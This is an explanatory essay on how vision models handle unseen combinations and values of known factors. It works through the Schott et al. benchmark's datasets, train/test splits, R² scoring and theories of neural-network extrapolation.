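# Do vision models generalise to unseen combinations and values of known factors? Evidence from large controlled benchmarks

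## What is held out, and how is success measured?

A vision model is a computer program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture as input and returns some fact about it, such as which object it shows, how large the object is, or where it stands. Engineers train the model by feeding it many pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers fit. Generalisation is the ability to give right answers for pictures that were not in the training data. Most tests of it are mild because the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures and closely resemble them. A stricter test checks whether a model can handle new combinations and values of familiar properties, as people easily do. Someone who has seen small red cubes and large blue balls will recognise a large red cube at first sight, and will also notice when a cube is bigger than any they have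 seen before.

Photographs from the web are poorly suited to the stricter test because nobody knows exactly which combinations of shape, colour and size they contain. Researchers therefore use controlled datasets, in which a program or a machine produces every picture from a short list of settings. Each setting is a *factor of variation* (factor for short), a property of the picture that can be adjusted independently of the others. Because the dataset contains every possible combination, experimenters can choose which ones a model sees. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) built the best-known benchmark of this kind in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 learning approaches, on part of the pictures in four datasets, and reported that all of them struggled on the rest. How much this result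 means depends on which pictures they withheld and how they scored the answers.

### Four datasets with known factors

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) intended *dSprites*, the simplest dataset, as a "unit test" for methods that try to discover factors without labels. Each image is 64 pixels on a side and shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The shape's size, orientation and position along each axis vary. Shapes3D (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*) contains renderings of a coloured solid in a simple room. The colours of the floor, wall and object vary, as do the object's shape and size and the orientation of the scene.

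MPI3D consists of real photographs, described by Gondal, Wuthrich and colleagues (2019) in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*. They mounted 3D-printed objects on the tip of a robot arm inside a closed black cage and photographed them with three cameras at different heights as the arm stepped through its positions. The arm has two joints, one turning about a vertical axis and the other about a horizontal axis, each through 180 degrees in 40 steps. Gondal and colleagues also rendered two simulated copies of the whole set, one realistic and one crude.

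Schott and colleagues made the fourth dataset, CelebGlow, themselves. They used Glow, a neural network that generates faces, to alter 1,000 faces in smile, hair blondness and age, with six steps for each.

| Dataset | Factors and number of values | Images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape 3, size 6, orientation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 |
| Shapes3D | floor colour 10, wall colour 10, object colour 10, size 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 480,000 |
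| MPI3D | object colour 6, shape 6, size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, first arm joint 40, second arm joint 40 | 1,036,800 |
| CelebGlow | smile 6, blondness 6, age 6, person 1,000 | 216,000 |

The number of images in each dataset is the product of the number of values each factor takes, so the total can be used to check the descriptions. Schott and colleagues list five sizes for dSprites in their appendix, but 3 × 5 × 40 × 32 × 32 is 614,400, not 737,280. Matthey and colleagues give six sizes, which produces the correct total. Gondal and colleagues say there are four object shapes but then name six, and only six gives the correct total for their dataset.

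### Reading the factors back from the picture

Each dataset has a process g that turns a list of factor values y into an image x, so x = g(y). For dSprites, g is the drawing program, and for MPI3D it is the robot, the lamps and the camera. The model receives x and must return y, so the ideal model is the inverse function f = g⁻¹.

A model can recover the factors from an image only if no two settings produce the same image. Matthey and colleagues therefore chose the smallest steps between factor values that still changed the pixels. Gondal and colleagues arranged the arm so that an object's axis of symmetry never lines up with an axis of the arm's motion, because otherwise the arm could turn a cylinder without changing the image.

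The *training support* is the set of factor values and combinations that can occur in the training data. A picture inside it is in-distribution, and a picture outside it is out-of-distribution. The same terms apply to single factor values, so a heart may have an out-of-distribution size and an in-distribution position. If an experimenter draws training pictures at random from all combinations, the support also includes the pictures that were not drawn, because they could have been. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) formally state that a real test of new combinations requires training and test supports with no combinations in common. The process that produces pictures and labels must also be the same in training and testing.

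This last clause separates the benchmark from older robustness tests, which add something foreign to the pictures at test time, such as blur or noise. Here the test pictures come from the same g, with the same factors at other settings. Schott and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from that: "Models that learn the correct mechanism should be able to generalize". A model that has found g⁻¹ will work whichever settings the experimenter held out, so a model that fails on them must have fitted the training pictures by some other rule.

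Such a rule is called a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a network must distinguish stars from moons, and in the training pictures the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network can solve this task equally well by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location, so test pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule it learned. Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network on the task, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes to other corners, because it had learned location. Schott's doctoral thesis, *Selected Inductive Biases in Neural Networks To Generalize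 Beyond the Training Domain* (2021), which includes the benchmark study, gives a second reason to distrust an ordinary test score. Large networks often have more adjustable parameters than training pictures, so many different rules fit the data, and networks that differ only in their random starting point can agree on familiar pictures but disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Failure on a single withheld picture proves that the model has not learned g⁻¹, because the true inverse is right everywhere. It does not prove that the model relies on the wrong property, as the star-and-moon network did. A model may measure size correctly up to the largest size it has seen, after which its estimates level off, and this is a "shortcut" only in a loose sense. Success proves less than failure, since a rule can hold for the withheld sizes and fail for even larger ones.

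It is also unclear what a model could be expected to work out from its training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the star-and-moon training pictures do not determine which rule the network was meant to learn, and Schott falls back on human performance as the standard for what should be possible. In a controlled dataset, the correct answer for a withheld picture is beyond dispute because the maker knows g, but whether the training pictures contain enough information to infer that answer depends on how pictures are withheld.

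### Four ways to divide a dataset

Schott and colleagues divide each dataset into training and test pictures in up to four ways, called splits. The baseline is the *random split*, which draws both sets at random from all combinations. This test is very easy because nearly every test picture has an almost identical one in the training set. In dSprites, for example, a picture whose size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position are all away from the ends of their ranges has eight others that differ from it by one step in one of these factors. If a third of the dataset goes to training, the chance that none of the eight is there is (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. A model could therefore score well by comparing each test picture with the training pictures it remembers.

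The *extrapolation split* withholds all values beyond a threshold at one end of a factor's range, so that a model might train on small and medium objects and meet large ones only in the test. On dSprites the training set keeps 4 of the 6 sizes, 32 of the 40 orientations, and 25 of the 32 positions along each axis. All three shapes stay. A picture qualifies for training only if all its factors are within range, so the shares multiply:

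(4/6) × (32/40) × (25/32) × (25/32) = 32.6%

The dSprites split has 240,000 training pictures and 497,280 test pictures. About 63% of the test pictures have exactly one factor out of range, such as a heart of a size not seen in training, in a familiar place and at a familiar angle. Another 30% have two factors out of range, and the remaining 7% have three or four. No test picture has all five out of range, because the shape is always one seen in training.

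In the *composition split* every single factor value occurs in training, but many combinations of values do not. Schott and colleagues describe it as "equivalent to extrapolation but with interchanged test and train sets". In the extrapolation split the training pictures fill a block in which every factor is within its limits, and the test gets everything outside the block. The composition split gives the block to the test and the surroundings to training, with the limits in different places. On dSprites, numbering the values of each factor from 0, the training set keeps a picture if its orientation index is 0 to 3, or its horizontal index is 0 to 2, or its vertical index is 0 to 2. One of the three conditions is enough. A picture lands in the test set only if it meets none of them, so the training share is

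1 − (36/40) × (29/32) × (29/32) = 26.1%

or 192,312 pictures. In the appendix table where Schott and colleagues set out how much data each split gives to each side, the headings for training and test have changed places. Anyone who takes the headings at their word will think that the models trained on the larger part and faced the smaller. The two products above give the opposite.

This is a severe test because almost three quarters of all combinations are missing from the training set. The training set is also lopsided. Among its pictures with a horizontal index of 3 or more, about half have a vertical index of 0 to 2, compared with fewer than a tenth in the full dataset. A shape far along one axis is therefore usually either close to the edge on the other or hardly rotated, and a model could learn that regularity as easily as the drawing rule.

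The composition split is also easier than its size suggests, because every test picture shares four of its five factor values with some training picture. Changing only a test picture's vertical, horizontal or orientation index to 0 gives a training picture. Every *pair* of values, such as a given orientation with a given horizontal position, also occurs in training, and only some triples of orientation, horizontal and vertical position are missing. Camposampiero and colleagues make this objection to all designs that cut one corner out of the space of combinations. They call it a shallower notion of composition, since a model that has learned pairs of factors jointly, rather than each factor separately, might still pass. However, the factor that differs can be far from its values in the matching training pictures. For a test picture at vertical index 31, the training pictures that match it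 in every other factor all lie in the first three rows, at least 29 steps away.

The *interpolation split* withholds some values in the middle of a factor's range. A model might train on the second and fourth of the dSprites sizes and never see the third. Every withheld value has trained values on both sides, so the model only has to fill a gap, whereas in extrapolation it must continue a trend past the last value it has seen. As before, the share of the dataset that remains depends on how many values the experimenter removes, not on which ones. Removing two sizes, eight orientations and seven positions along each axis leaves 32.6% of dSprites whether the removed values come from the middle or the end. Comparing two splits matched in this way isolates the effect of where the withheld values lie.

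The splits do not all affect the same factors. On dSprites, extrapolation affects size, orientation and both positions. Interpolation can affect only the same four, because both splits need ordered values and shape has none. Composition involves only orientation and the two positions, so every size and every shape appears in training with every value of each other factor. A composition split could also include categories like shape, since withholding combinations requires no order, but the dSprites split does not.

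The choice is narrower still on MPI3D, where the composition split withholds only some of the 40 × 40 = 1,600 combinations of the two arm joints. All 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 648 combinations of the other five factors occur in training. A low score on this split means that a model has trouble with unfamiliar poses of the robot arm. The split does not test whether a model can recognise a blue cone after training on blue cubes and red cones, which is what most people understand by unseen combinations. The benchmark's choice of factors may therefore be unfair.

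### The R² score

Each model returns a number for each factor, and Schott and colleagues need a measure of how far off the numbers are. They first rescale every factor so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Then they compute, for each factor,

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the factor)

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the model's answer and the true value. The variance measures how widely the true values spread around their average, and Schott and colleagues compute it over the full dataset, not just the test pictures. A perfect model has no error and scores 1. A model that always answers with the overall average scores 0 over the full dataset, because its error there equals the variance.

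For example, the six sizes in dSprites, after rescaling, are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.117. In the extrapolation split, a model trains on the first four sizes, and 0.8 and 1 appear only in the test set. Suppose these two sizes occur equally often, and consider four models that behave differently on them.

| Model's answer for sizes 0.8 and 1 | Squared errors | Mean squared error | R² |
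|---|---|---|---|
| the true size each time | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| always 0.6, the largest size in training | 0.04 and 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| always 0.5, the average of all six sizes | 0.09 and 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.46 |
| always 0.3, the average of the training sizes | 0.25 and 0.49 | 0.37 | −2.17 |

Guessing the average scores 0 when the test covers the whole range. It scores below 0 in the third row because the test pictures all come from the upper end, where the average is a bad guess, while the denominator still reflects the full range. A model can therefore get a negative score on withheld values just by predicting too close to the middle of the values it knows. The score has no lower limit. Schott and colleagues cut negative values off at zero in their bar charts but keep them in their appendix tables, so a bar of zero height can represent a small failure or a large one.

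A score for a whole test set is harder to interpret, because most factors of most test pictures are in range even in the extrapolation split. On dSprites, size is out of range in 49% of the test pictures, each of the two positions in 32%, and orientation in 30%. Suppose a model reads every in-range size perfectly and answers 0.6 for everything larger. It scores 0.14 on the withheld sizes alone, as in the second row, but 0.58 over the complete test set, because size is in range in about half of the pictures and the model makes no error there. Averaging over all five factors can raise the score further, since shape is never out of range. A model can therefore reach an average R² of 0.58 even if it cannot predict values outside its training range. Measuring how models treat unfamiliar values requires scoring the out-of-range factors separately.

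## How did 2,000 models do on held-out values and combinations?

Many rules can fit a network's training pictures, and which one it learns depends partly on its inductive bias, a tendency to favour some rules over others. This bias can come from the network's architecture, the kind of feedback it receives in training, or other pictures it trained on earlier. Schott and colleagues (ICLR 2022) chose 17 approaches that cover all of these sources, so their benchmark compares biases as much as networks.

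### What the approaches build in

Some of the approaches learn to represent pictures without factor labels, or with only a weak hint, such as being told that two pictures differ in only a few factors. The network turns each picture into a short list of numbers, its internal code. Schott and colleagues then freeze the code and use the labels to train a small model, called a readout, on it. These approaches are meant to produce a disentangled code, with one part for size, another for position and so on, so that an unfamiliar size would leave the rest of the code unchanged.

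Other networks have already been trained on a large general image collection. Schott and colleagues fine-tune these, meaning they continue the training on the controlled pictures.

The remaining networks train from scratch on images labelled with the correct factor values. Their benchmark results are the easiest to interpret, because everything they have learned about size or colour comes from the training split. They differ in architecture.

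The simplest architecture is the multilayer perceptron, in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. Its design doesn't depend on the input being an image, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way wouldn't affect how well it trains.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over the picture, using the same weights at every position. If a heart moves four pixels to the right, the filter's response also moves four pixels to the right, so the network does not have to relearn hearts for each position. This helps it recognise the heart but does little to help it report where the heart is, because later layers still have to turn the position of the response into a number. If those layers have a separate weight for each position, training does not correct the weights for positions that no training shape occupied.

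Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) isolated this weakness in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, using pictures even simpler than dSprites. They drew a 9-by-9 square on a 64-by-64 canvas, which allows 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions. They withheld one quadrant of the canvas, which makes this a composition split with one corner missing.

In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the network received a pair of coordinates and had to light up the matching pixel. Ordinary convolutional networks got almost none of the withheld quadrant right. Even when a random fifth of the positions was withheld, the best of these networks reached only 86%, with about 200,000 adjustable weights and more than an hour of training. The reverse task, reporting the coordinates of a single white pixel, is closer to what the benchmark of Schott and colleagues requires. On this task,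 a four-layer network came within half a pixel on the random split but failed completely on the quadrant. A smaller network without fully connected layers missed by around five pixels on the quadrant but did poorly on the random split.

The remedy, CoordConv, gives the filters two extra input channels that hold each pixel's row and column numbers, which the network can use or ignore. With these channels, a network of 7,500 weights solved the first task perfectly on both splits after 10 to 20 seconds of training, and a network of 900 weights generalised on both splits of the reverse task. If CNNs struggle with held-out positions only because they have no access to location, CoordConv should also fix the problem in the benchmark.

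*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extended weight sharing from shifts to rotations and reflections. If a filter responds to an upright heart, a rotated copy of it responds to a heart on its side, so the network should need fewer orientations in training. The method works with a discrete set of rotations, such as quarter turns. A later layer must still convert the response to a rotated heart into the correct angle, and weight sharing does not supply the value of an angle that never occurred in training.

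*Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the spatial transformer, a module that learns, without extra labels, to compute from the picture itself how to shift, scale or turn it before the next layers process it. Its purpose is invariance, so that later layers receive the heart in a standard pose wherever it started out. This helps the network name the object, but in the benchmark the network must also predict size, orientation and position, which the module tends to remove.

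The last two designs add no assumption about geometry to ordinary convolution. In a residual network, or ResNet, a shortcut connection adds a block's input x to the function F(x) that its layers compute, so the block outputs F(x) + x. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced this shortcut, which needs no additional weights and makes very deep networks easier to train. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all the layers before it. A network with L layers then has L(L + 1)/2 connections instead of L, or 55 instead of 10 for ten layers. Late layers can therefore reuse features from early layers, such as a patch of plain colour, without any loss.

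### Training

Schott and colleagues trained each supervised network for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 pictures, from three random starting points, or seeds. Each run processed 32 million pictures. That is more than 130 passes through the 240,000 training pictures in the extrapolation split of dSprites, so too little training is an unlikely cause of failure there. The pretrained networks were trained for 50,000 further steps. The whole study took about 20,000 hours on graphics processors, equivalent to more than two years on a single processor.

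Running all 17 approaches on four datasets and four splits with three seeds would give 17 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 816 models, so more than half of the 2,000 must be further variants of the same approaches. The large number of runs guards against an unlucky setting or seed, but the evidence about which kinds of bias help comes from 17 cases.

### The robot arm

MPI3D, the set of real photographs of a robot arm, produced some of the worst results. The R² scores of three networks trained from scratch, in percent, are these:

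| Network | Random split | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50 (50 layers) | 100 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| DenseNet | 100 | 44.0 | 54.6 | 7.0 |

The random split shows that the networks can work out the answers from the photographs. The other scores are easier to interpret as errors in degrees. One joint of the arm has 40 positions spread over 180 degrees. Someone who ignored the picture and always guessed the middle of the range would have a typical error (root mean squared error) of 11.5 positions, or about 52 degrees. On that joint, an R² of 99.8% corresponds to a typical error of half a position. An R² of 34.7% corresponds to about nine positions, or 42 degrees, which is not much better than ignoring the picture.

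Of the three networks, DenseNet does best on composition and interpolation but worst on extrapolation, while ResNet-50 does worst on composition and best on extrapolation. With three seeds per network, a gap of a few points means little, but DenseNet's lead of at least 25 points on interpolation is unlikely to be chance. Reusing early features may help a network interpolate, but it evidently does not help it extrapolate, where DenseNet loses 93 points. Extrapolation gives the lowest score in every row. These scores are averages that include factors within their training range, so scores on the withheld values alone are lower.

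The composition scores are the most surprising. Camposampiero and colleagues count this study's composition test among the mild ones. Each MPI3D test picture shares six of its seven factor values with its nearest training picture, yet the networks score only 26% to 44%.

The split withholds only combinations of the two joints. A network that predicted the other five factors perfectly and always guessed the middle of the range for both joints would average at least 5/7, or 71%, over the seven factors. All three networks score much lower. Either their predictions for the joints are worse than a constant mid-range guess, or the unfamiliar poses also make them worse at predicting the other factors, such as the object's colour and shape.

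The training poses help explain how a trained network can do worse than an uninformed guess. In a composition split of this type, at least one joint is always near an end of its range during training. If both joints have the same limit and about 30% of poses are used for training, that joint is within the first six or seven of its 40 positions. A network that learned this pattern might predict one joint correctly but always put the other at about the fourth position, in the middle of the first seven. In the test poses, the second joint is on average 20 positions away from there, so its R² would be about −270%. If the network predicted the other six factors perfectly, its average R² over all seven would be about 47%. This network is hypothetical, but its score is close to DenseNet's 44%. An average of 47% therefore need not mean that a network gets every factor about half right.

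Another reason for the difficulty is that the joint that tilts the arm turns with the base, so the effect of a tilt on the image depends on which way the arm faces. When the arm is side-on to the camera, tilting swings the object in an arc across the image. When the arm points at the camera, tilting changes how near the object is and how much of the arm is visible. The composition split withholds combinations of base rotation and tilt. In training, the full range of tilts occurs only when the base is within about 30 degrees of one end of its range, so the network has little from which to learn what tilting looks like from other directions. Gondal and colleagues give connected joints as an example of factors that may form a hierarchy and be independent of other factors only when taken together.

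### The coloured room

On Shapes3D, most models score 99 to 100% on the composition split and fail only on the extrapolation split. On the robot arm, the same kinds of networks, trained in the same way, fell to a third of their random-split score.

Schott and colleagues explain the difference by the layout of the images. The floor, wall and object in Shapes3D are always in the same places, so a network can learn to identify the floor colour from pixels near the bottom edge, the wall colour from pixels near the top, and the object colour from pixels in the centre, each independently of the others. The three colours form 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, but this network needs to learn only ten colours for each of three surfaces, or 30 in total. It can therefore handle a combination that was missing from training.

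The same explanation applies to the failure on extrapolation. A floor colour beyond the threshold never appears at the bottom of a training picture, so the network has not learned what to output for it, however well it separates floor from wall.

The explanation fits the colours better than the object's size and shape, which both change the same pixels in the centre of the picture. If it is right, composition scores should fall when the object moves around the room or the camera moves around the object, because the colours would no longer keep to fixed pixels. MPI3D is partly such a case, since the arm carries the object across the image, but its composition split leaves all combinations of colour in training, so it cannot show whether colour in particular becomes harder to combine once things move.

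In dSprites and MPI3D, a single pixel rarely reveals the value of any factor. A white pixel in dSprites may belong to a large heart centred far away or to a small square nearby, and only the whole outline distinguishes them. A high composition score on Shapes3D is therefore good evidence that networks can treat factors separately when the image already separates them, but weaker evidence that they can separate factors whose effects overlap.

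### Filling gaps in dSprites

Interpolation on dSprites is another exception. Several models score almost as well with values missing from the middle of the ranges as they do on the random split. On MPI3D, the CNN drops from 99.8% to 26.3% on the same test.

Part of the reason lies in how finely the factors are divided. Consider a network that cannot interpolate at all and answers, for any withheld value, with a trained value one step away. For a factor with n evenly spaced values the variance is (n² − 1)/12 in units of squared steps, and an error of one step gives

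R² = 1 − 12/(n² − 1)

| Factor | Number of values | R² on withheld values, one step off |
|---|---|---|
| camera height (MPI3D) | 3 | −50% |
| size (dSprites) | 6 | 66% |
| horizontal or vertical position (dSprites) | 32 | 99% |
| orientation (dSprites), either arm joint (MPI3D) | 40 | 99% |

A network that only matches each picture to a close neighbour from training scores nearly full marks on a finely divided factor and below zero on a coarse one. On a dSprites picture with withheld values for size, orientation and both positions, it would still average about 92% across the five factors if it read shape correctly. Interpolation on dSprites can therefore look successful even if the network has learned nothing about the values in between. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that convolutional networks could not reliably fill in even single missing pixels surrounded by trained ones, but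 their first task was to draw a position, not read one.

This does not explain the low scores on MPI3D. Only camera height and the two joints have middle values that can be withheld. A network that was always one step off on all three and read the other four factors correctly would score about 78%. Even if the withheld joint positions were eight in a row, a network that answered with the nearest trained position would score 94% on the joint. The measured scores are between 26% and 55%, so the networks do not even give an unfamiliar view values close to those of the nearest familiar one.

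Camera height may play a part in that. If the middle camera were missing from training, every test picture would show the scene from a new angle, and the model would have to read every factor from a changed image. If one of 40 joint positions were missing, the test pictures would look almost the same as training pictures at neighbouring positions. On MPI3D, Schott and colleagues examine the separate influence of several factors, including camera height. The steps in the label don't show how much of the picture changes from one value to the next, and this probably matters as much as whether the value lies inside or outside the trained range.

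### Faces, and the question of realism

On CelebGlow, a set of generated faces, the models' performance drops only slightly on composition and interpolation. Each step in smile, blondness or age changes a face slightly and in much the same region, such as the mouth for a smile or the hair for blondness. Schott and colleagues' layout argument for Shapes3D may also apply here, though age affects the face more broadly.

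This result fits poorly with another conclusion of Schott and colleagues, that generalisation drops significantly between the artificial datasets and the more realistic ones. The comparison of Shapes3D with MPI3D appears to support that conclusion, and a study by Gondal and colleagues gives some independent reason to expect it. They trained six methods that compress and reconstruct images on all three versions of MPI3D. The methods reconstructed the crude renderings best, the realistic renderings less well and the photographs worst. In photographs, lenses distort colours and real surfaces reflect light unevenly, and a model has to handle both.

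The supervised networks score 99.8 to 100% on photographs from the random split, so photographic detail did not stop them from identifying the factors when the test pictures came from the same combinations. MPI3D also differs from Shapes3D in ways other than realism, and any of them could account for the lower scores. Its objects move, its two joints interact, and its composition split removes poses but not colours. The simulated copies allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same factors as the photographs. If a network trained on the crude renderings also fell to about a third of its random-split score when the same poses were missing, the cause would be the arm rather than photographic detail.

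### How strong the negative result is

Schott and colleagues report that all the models "struggle to learn the underlying mechanism", regardless of supervision or architecture. This is true if the mechanism means g⁻¹, the true inverse, since no model passes every split, including the weakly supervised and pretrained networks. Among the networks trained from scratch, built-in assumptions about shifts, rotations and coordinates did not change the outcome. A bias such as CoordConv's was enough for a single square on an empty canvas, but it covers only one factor, and the benchmark varies three to seven at once.

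Vision models' results on unseen cases vary more than the summary suggests. Removing combinations lowers most models' scores by no more than about a point on Shapes3D, but lowers ResNet-50's by almost 74 points on MPI3D. Removing middle values hardly affects several models on dSprites, but lowers the scores of all three networks on the robot arm by 45 points or more. Extrapolation is the most consistent failure. Models fail at it even on Shapes3D, where most pass the composition split. For unseen combinations, the outcome depends on which factors the experimenter withholds and whether their effects overlap in the picture. Models handle new combinations of floor and wall colours with almost no loss, but do much worse on new combinations of an arm's joint positions.

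## What do models predict when a factor leaves its training range?

The benchmark's models fail most consistently on the extrapolation split, but a low average score does not show what they predicted. If a heart is further to the right than any in training, a model might predict the rightmost position from training, or the middle of the range. It might also get the position right and misjudge the size. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott and colleagues investigated this by scoring each factor separately and comparing the errors of different models.

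### One factor fails while the others hold

When a single factor lies outside its training range, the models predict that factor poorly but predict the others nearly as well as on the random split, though with more variance. Schott and colleagues call this modularity. The architecture does not guarantee it, because a supervised network computes all its predictions from the same layers, and an unfamiliar position could have worsened its predictions of size and shape too. Image generators also mostly fail on one factor at a time.

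The finding covers only pictures with one factor out of range, and the low average scores on the robot arm suggest that the models make further errors there. The extrapolation tests always keep the unordered factors (object colour, object shape and background colour) in range. If the CNN predicted these three perfectly, its average of 18.3% over seven factors would require the other four to average about −43%. That is possible, but predictions of the in-range factors may also get worse when two or three others leave their range together. An analysis of one factor at a time would miss this effect.

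### Different models make similar errors

On three of the datasets, the errors of different models correlate with each other at 0.57 or more and with the true values at −0.48 or lower. If an error is the prediction minus the true value, the negative correlation means that predictions fall further short the further out the true value lies.

This shared shortfall explains part of the similarity. The dSprites extrapolation split withholds horizontal positions 25 to 31. Suppose one model predicts 24, the last trained position, for every withheld position y, and another predicts 12. Their errors are 24 − y and 12 − y, which correlate perfectly, although the first model is off by 4 positions on average and the second by 16. Models with highly correlated errors can therefore make very different predictions.

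The shortfall does not explain all of the correlation between models' errors. If two models' errors were related only through the true value, their correlation would be the product of each one's correlation with the true value. A model whose errors correlate with the true value at −0.48 could then reach at most 0.48 with any other model, which is less than the 0.57 observed. The models must have something else in common, such as doing badly on the same pictures. They differ in architecture, so the most likely source is the training data, which may not determine how a factor continues past its last value.

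### What the ratio r can show

To see whether predictions lean towards the middle of the range, Schott and colleagues compute a ratio for each out-of-range factor:

r = |prediction − mean| / |truth − mean|

The mean is the factor's average in training, which is 12 for horizontal position on dSprites. A correct prediction gives r = 1, a prediction closer to the mean than the true value is gives r < 1, and one that overshoots the true value gives r > 1. The table shows r for an image at position 31 under several patterns of predictions, with the R² each pattern would give over all the withheld positions.

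| Model's answer for positions 25 to 31 | Answer at 31 | r at 31 | R² over 25 to 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the true position | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| rises past 24 at half the correct rate | 27.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| always 24, the edge of the training range | 24 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| always 18 | 18 | 0.32 | −0.22 |
| always 12, the training mean | 12 | 0 | −2.05 |
| always 0, the opposite edge | 0 | 0.63 | −8.24 |

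Every row below the first has r below 1. This shows that the models under-predict, but not whether they are stuck at the edge of the training range or have moved part of the way back to the mean. Because r uses absolute values, it is also the same for a model that predicts 24 and one that predicts 0, which is at the wrong end of the picture. A model that guessed at random between 0 and 24 would average r = 0.33 at position 31, almost the same as one that always predicted 18.

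Pooling the ratios over many pictures makes them even harder to interpret, because a ratio of 0.8 means a prediction of 22.4 at position 25, which is inside the training range, but 27.2 at position 31, which is outside it. A fairer test compares each r with the ratio for a model that always predicts the edge of the training range. That ratio is 12/(y − 12), which falls from 0.92 at position 25 to 0.63 at position 31. Ratios consistently below it would be evidence of a pull towards the mean, provided the predictions lie on the correct side of the mean. The R² column separates the patterns better, since a model that predicts the edge scores 0.77 and one that predicts the mean scores −2.05.

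### Straight lines

Most modern vision networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A network of these units computes a function made of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. Training places the bends where they help fit the data. Bends beyond the training range would not improve the fit, so the function continues there along its last straight piece.

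Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, measured how soon the predictions of ReLU networks become linear outside the training range. They trained fully connected networks on several nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions beyond that range. The lines fitted with an R² above 0.99, so the predictions became linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training data. They also proved a related result for two-layer networks in an idealised setting, with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and the difference between the two shrinks in proportion to one over the distance.

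A straight line is the right continuation if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that the idealised network then learns the function everywhere, provided the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input dimension constant in training, or restricted some dimensions to only positive or only negative values, the networks extrapolated badly even on linear targets. The networks generally failed to extrapolate on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

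These results do not apply directly to the benchmark. The origin is the all-black image, and moving away from it in a fixed direction multiplies every pixel by the same number, which makes the image brighter. None of the benchmark's factors does this. When a heart moves sideways, for example, it lights the same number of pixels in different places, so the image stays at the same distance from the origin. That distance can also affect extrapolation. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds that a ReLU network in the same idealised setting extrapolates quadratically near the origin.

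Nor does a straight line imply under-prediction. The six dSprites sizes run from half scale to full scale in equal steps, and training stops at 0.8. Consider a network that judges the size of one shape by counting white pixels, a number that grows with the square of the scale. Between scales 0.7 and 0.8 the squared scale rises from 0.49 to 0.64. If the network continues that last piece to full scale, where the square is 1, it answers

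0.8 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.64)/(0.64 − 0.49) = 1.04

This is slightly too large (r = 1.1). Errors that run against the truth would then need a different explanation, at least for size.

### Constants

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, drift towards a constant instead. They trained convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on inputs such as sketches, noisy images and blurred faces. To measure how different the test inputs were from the training inputs, they trained a small model to tell the two apart. The more easily it did so, the closer the networks' predictions came to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a network trained on squared error, this is the average training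 label, which corresponds to r = 0.

In Kang and colleagues' explanation, a trained layer responds mostly to the few directions in its input that the training pictures use. The features of an unfamiliar picture lie partly outside those directions, so the layer passes on a weaker signal. The next layer weakens it again, and the output depends more and more on the biases, the constants that a network adds whatever the input. When the researchers computed the last layers' output for a signal of zero, it was close to the best constant answer.

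Kang and colleagues also describe cases where predictions do not drift towards the constant. In one, networks that estimated age from faces gave predictions closer to the constant when the pictures were blurred, but further from it when the pictures contained impulse noise (scattered corrupted pixels). The noise strengthened the internal signal and raised the predicted ages. The researchers suspect that the networks responded to uneven texture as if it were wrinkles.

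It is doubtful that this happens in the benchmark, for two reasons. Kang and colleagues assume that the true answers have much the same distribution in testing as in training, which the extrapolation split rules out. Their test images also contain something foreign, such as blur, whereas the benchmark deliberately avoids this and makes much milder changes, such as placing a heart seven steps to the right.

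The other difficulty is modularity, meaning that when one factor leaves its training range, the benchmark's models still predict the other factors nearly as well as before. If the whole signal faded, the predictions for every factor would move towards their averages. At most, the part of the signal that carries the unfamiliar factor could fade. Kang and colleagues measured the strength of the signal as a whole, so their experiments do not show whether one part can fade alone.

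### When each pattern occurs

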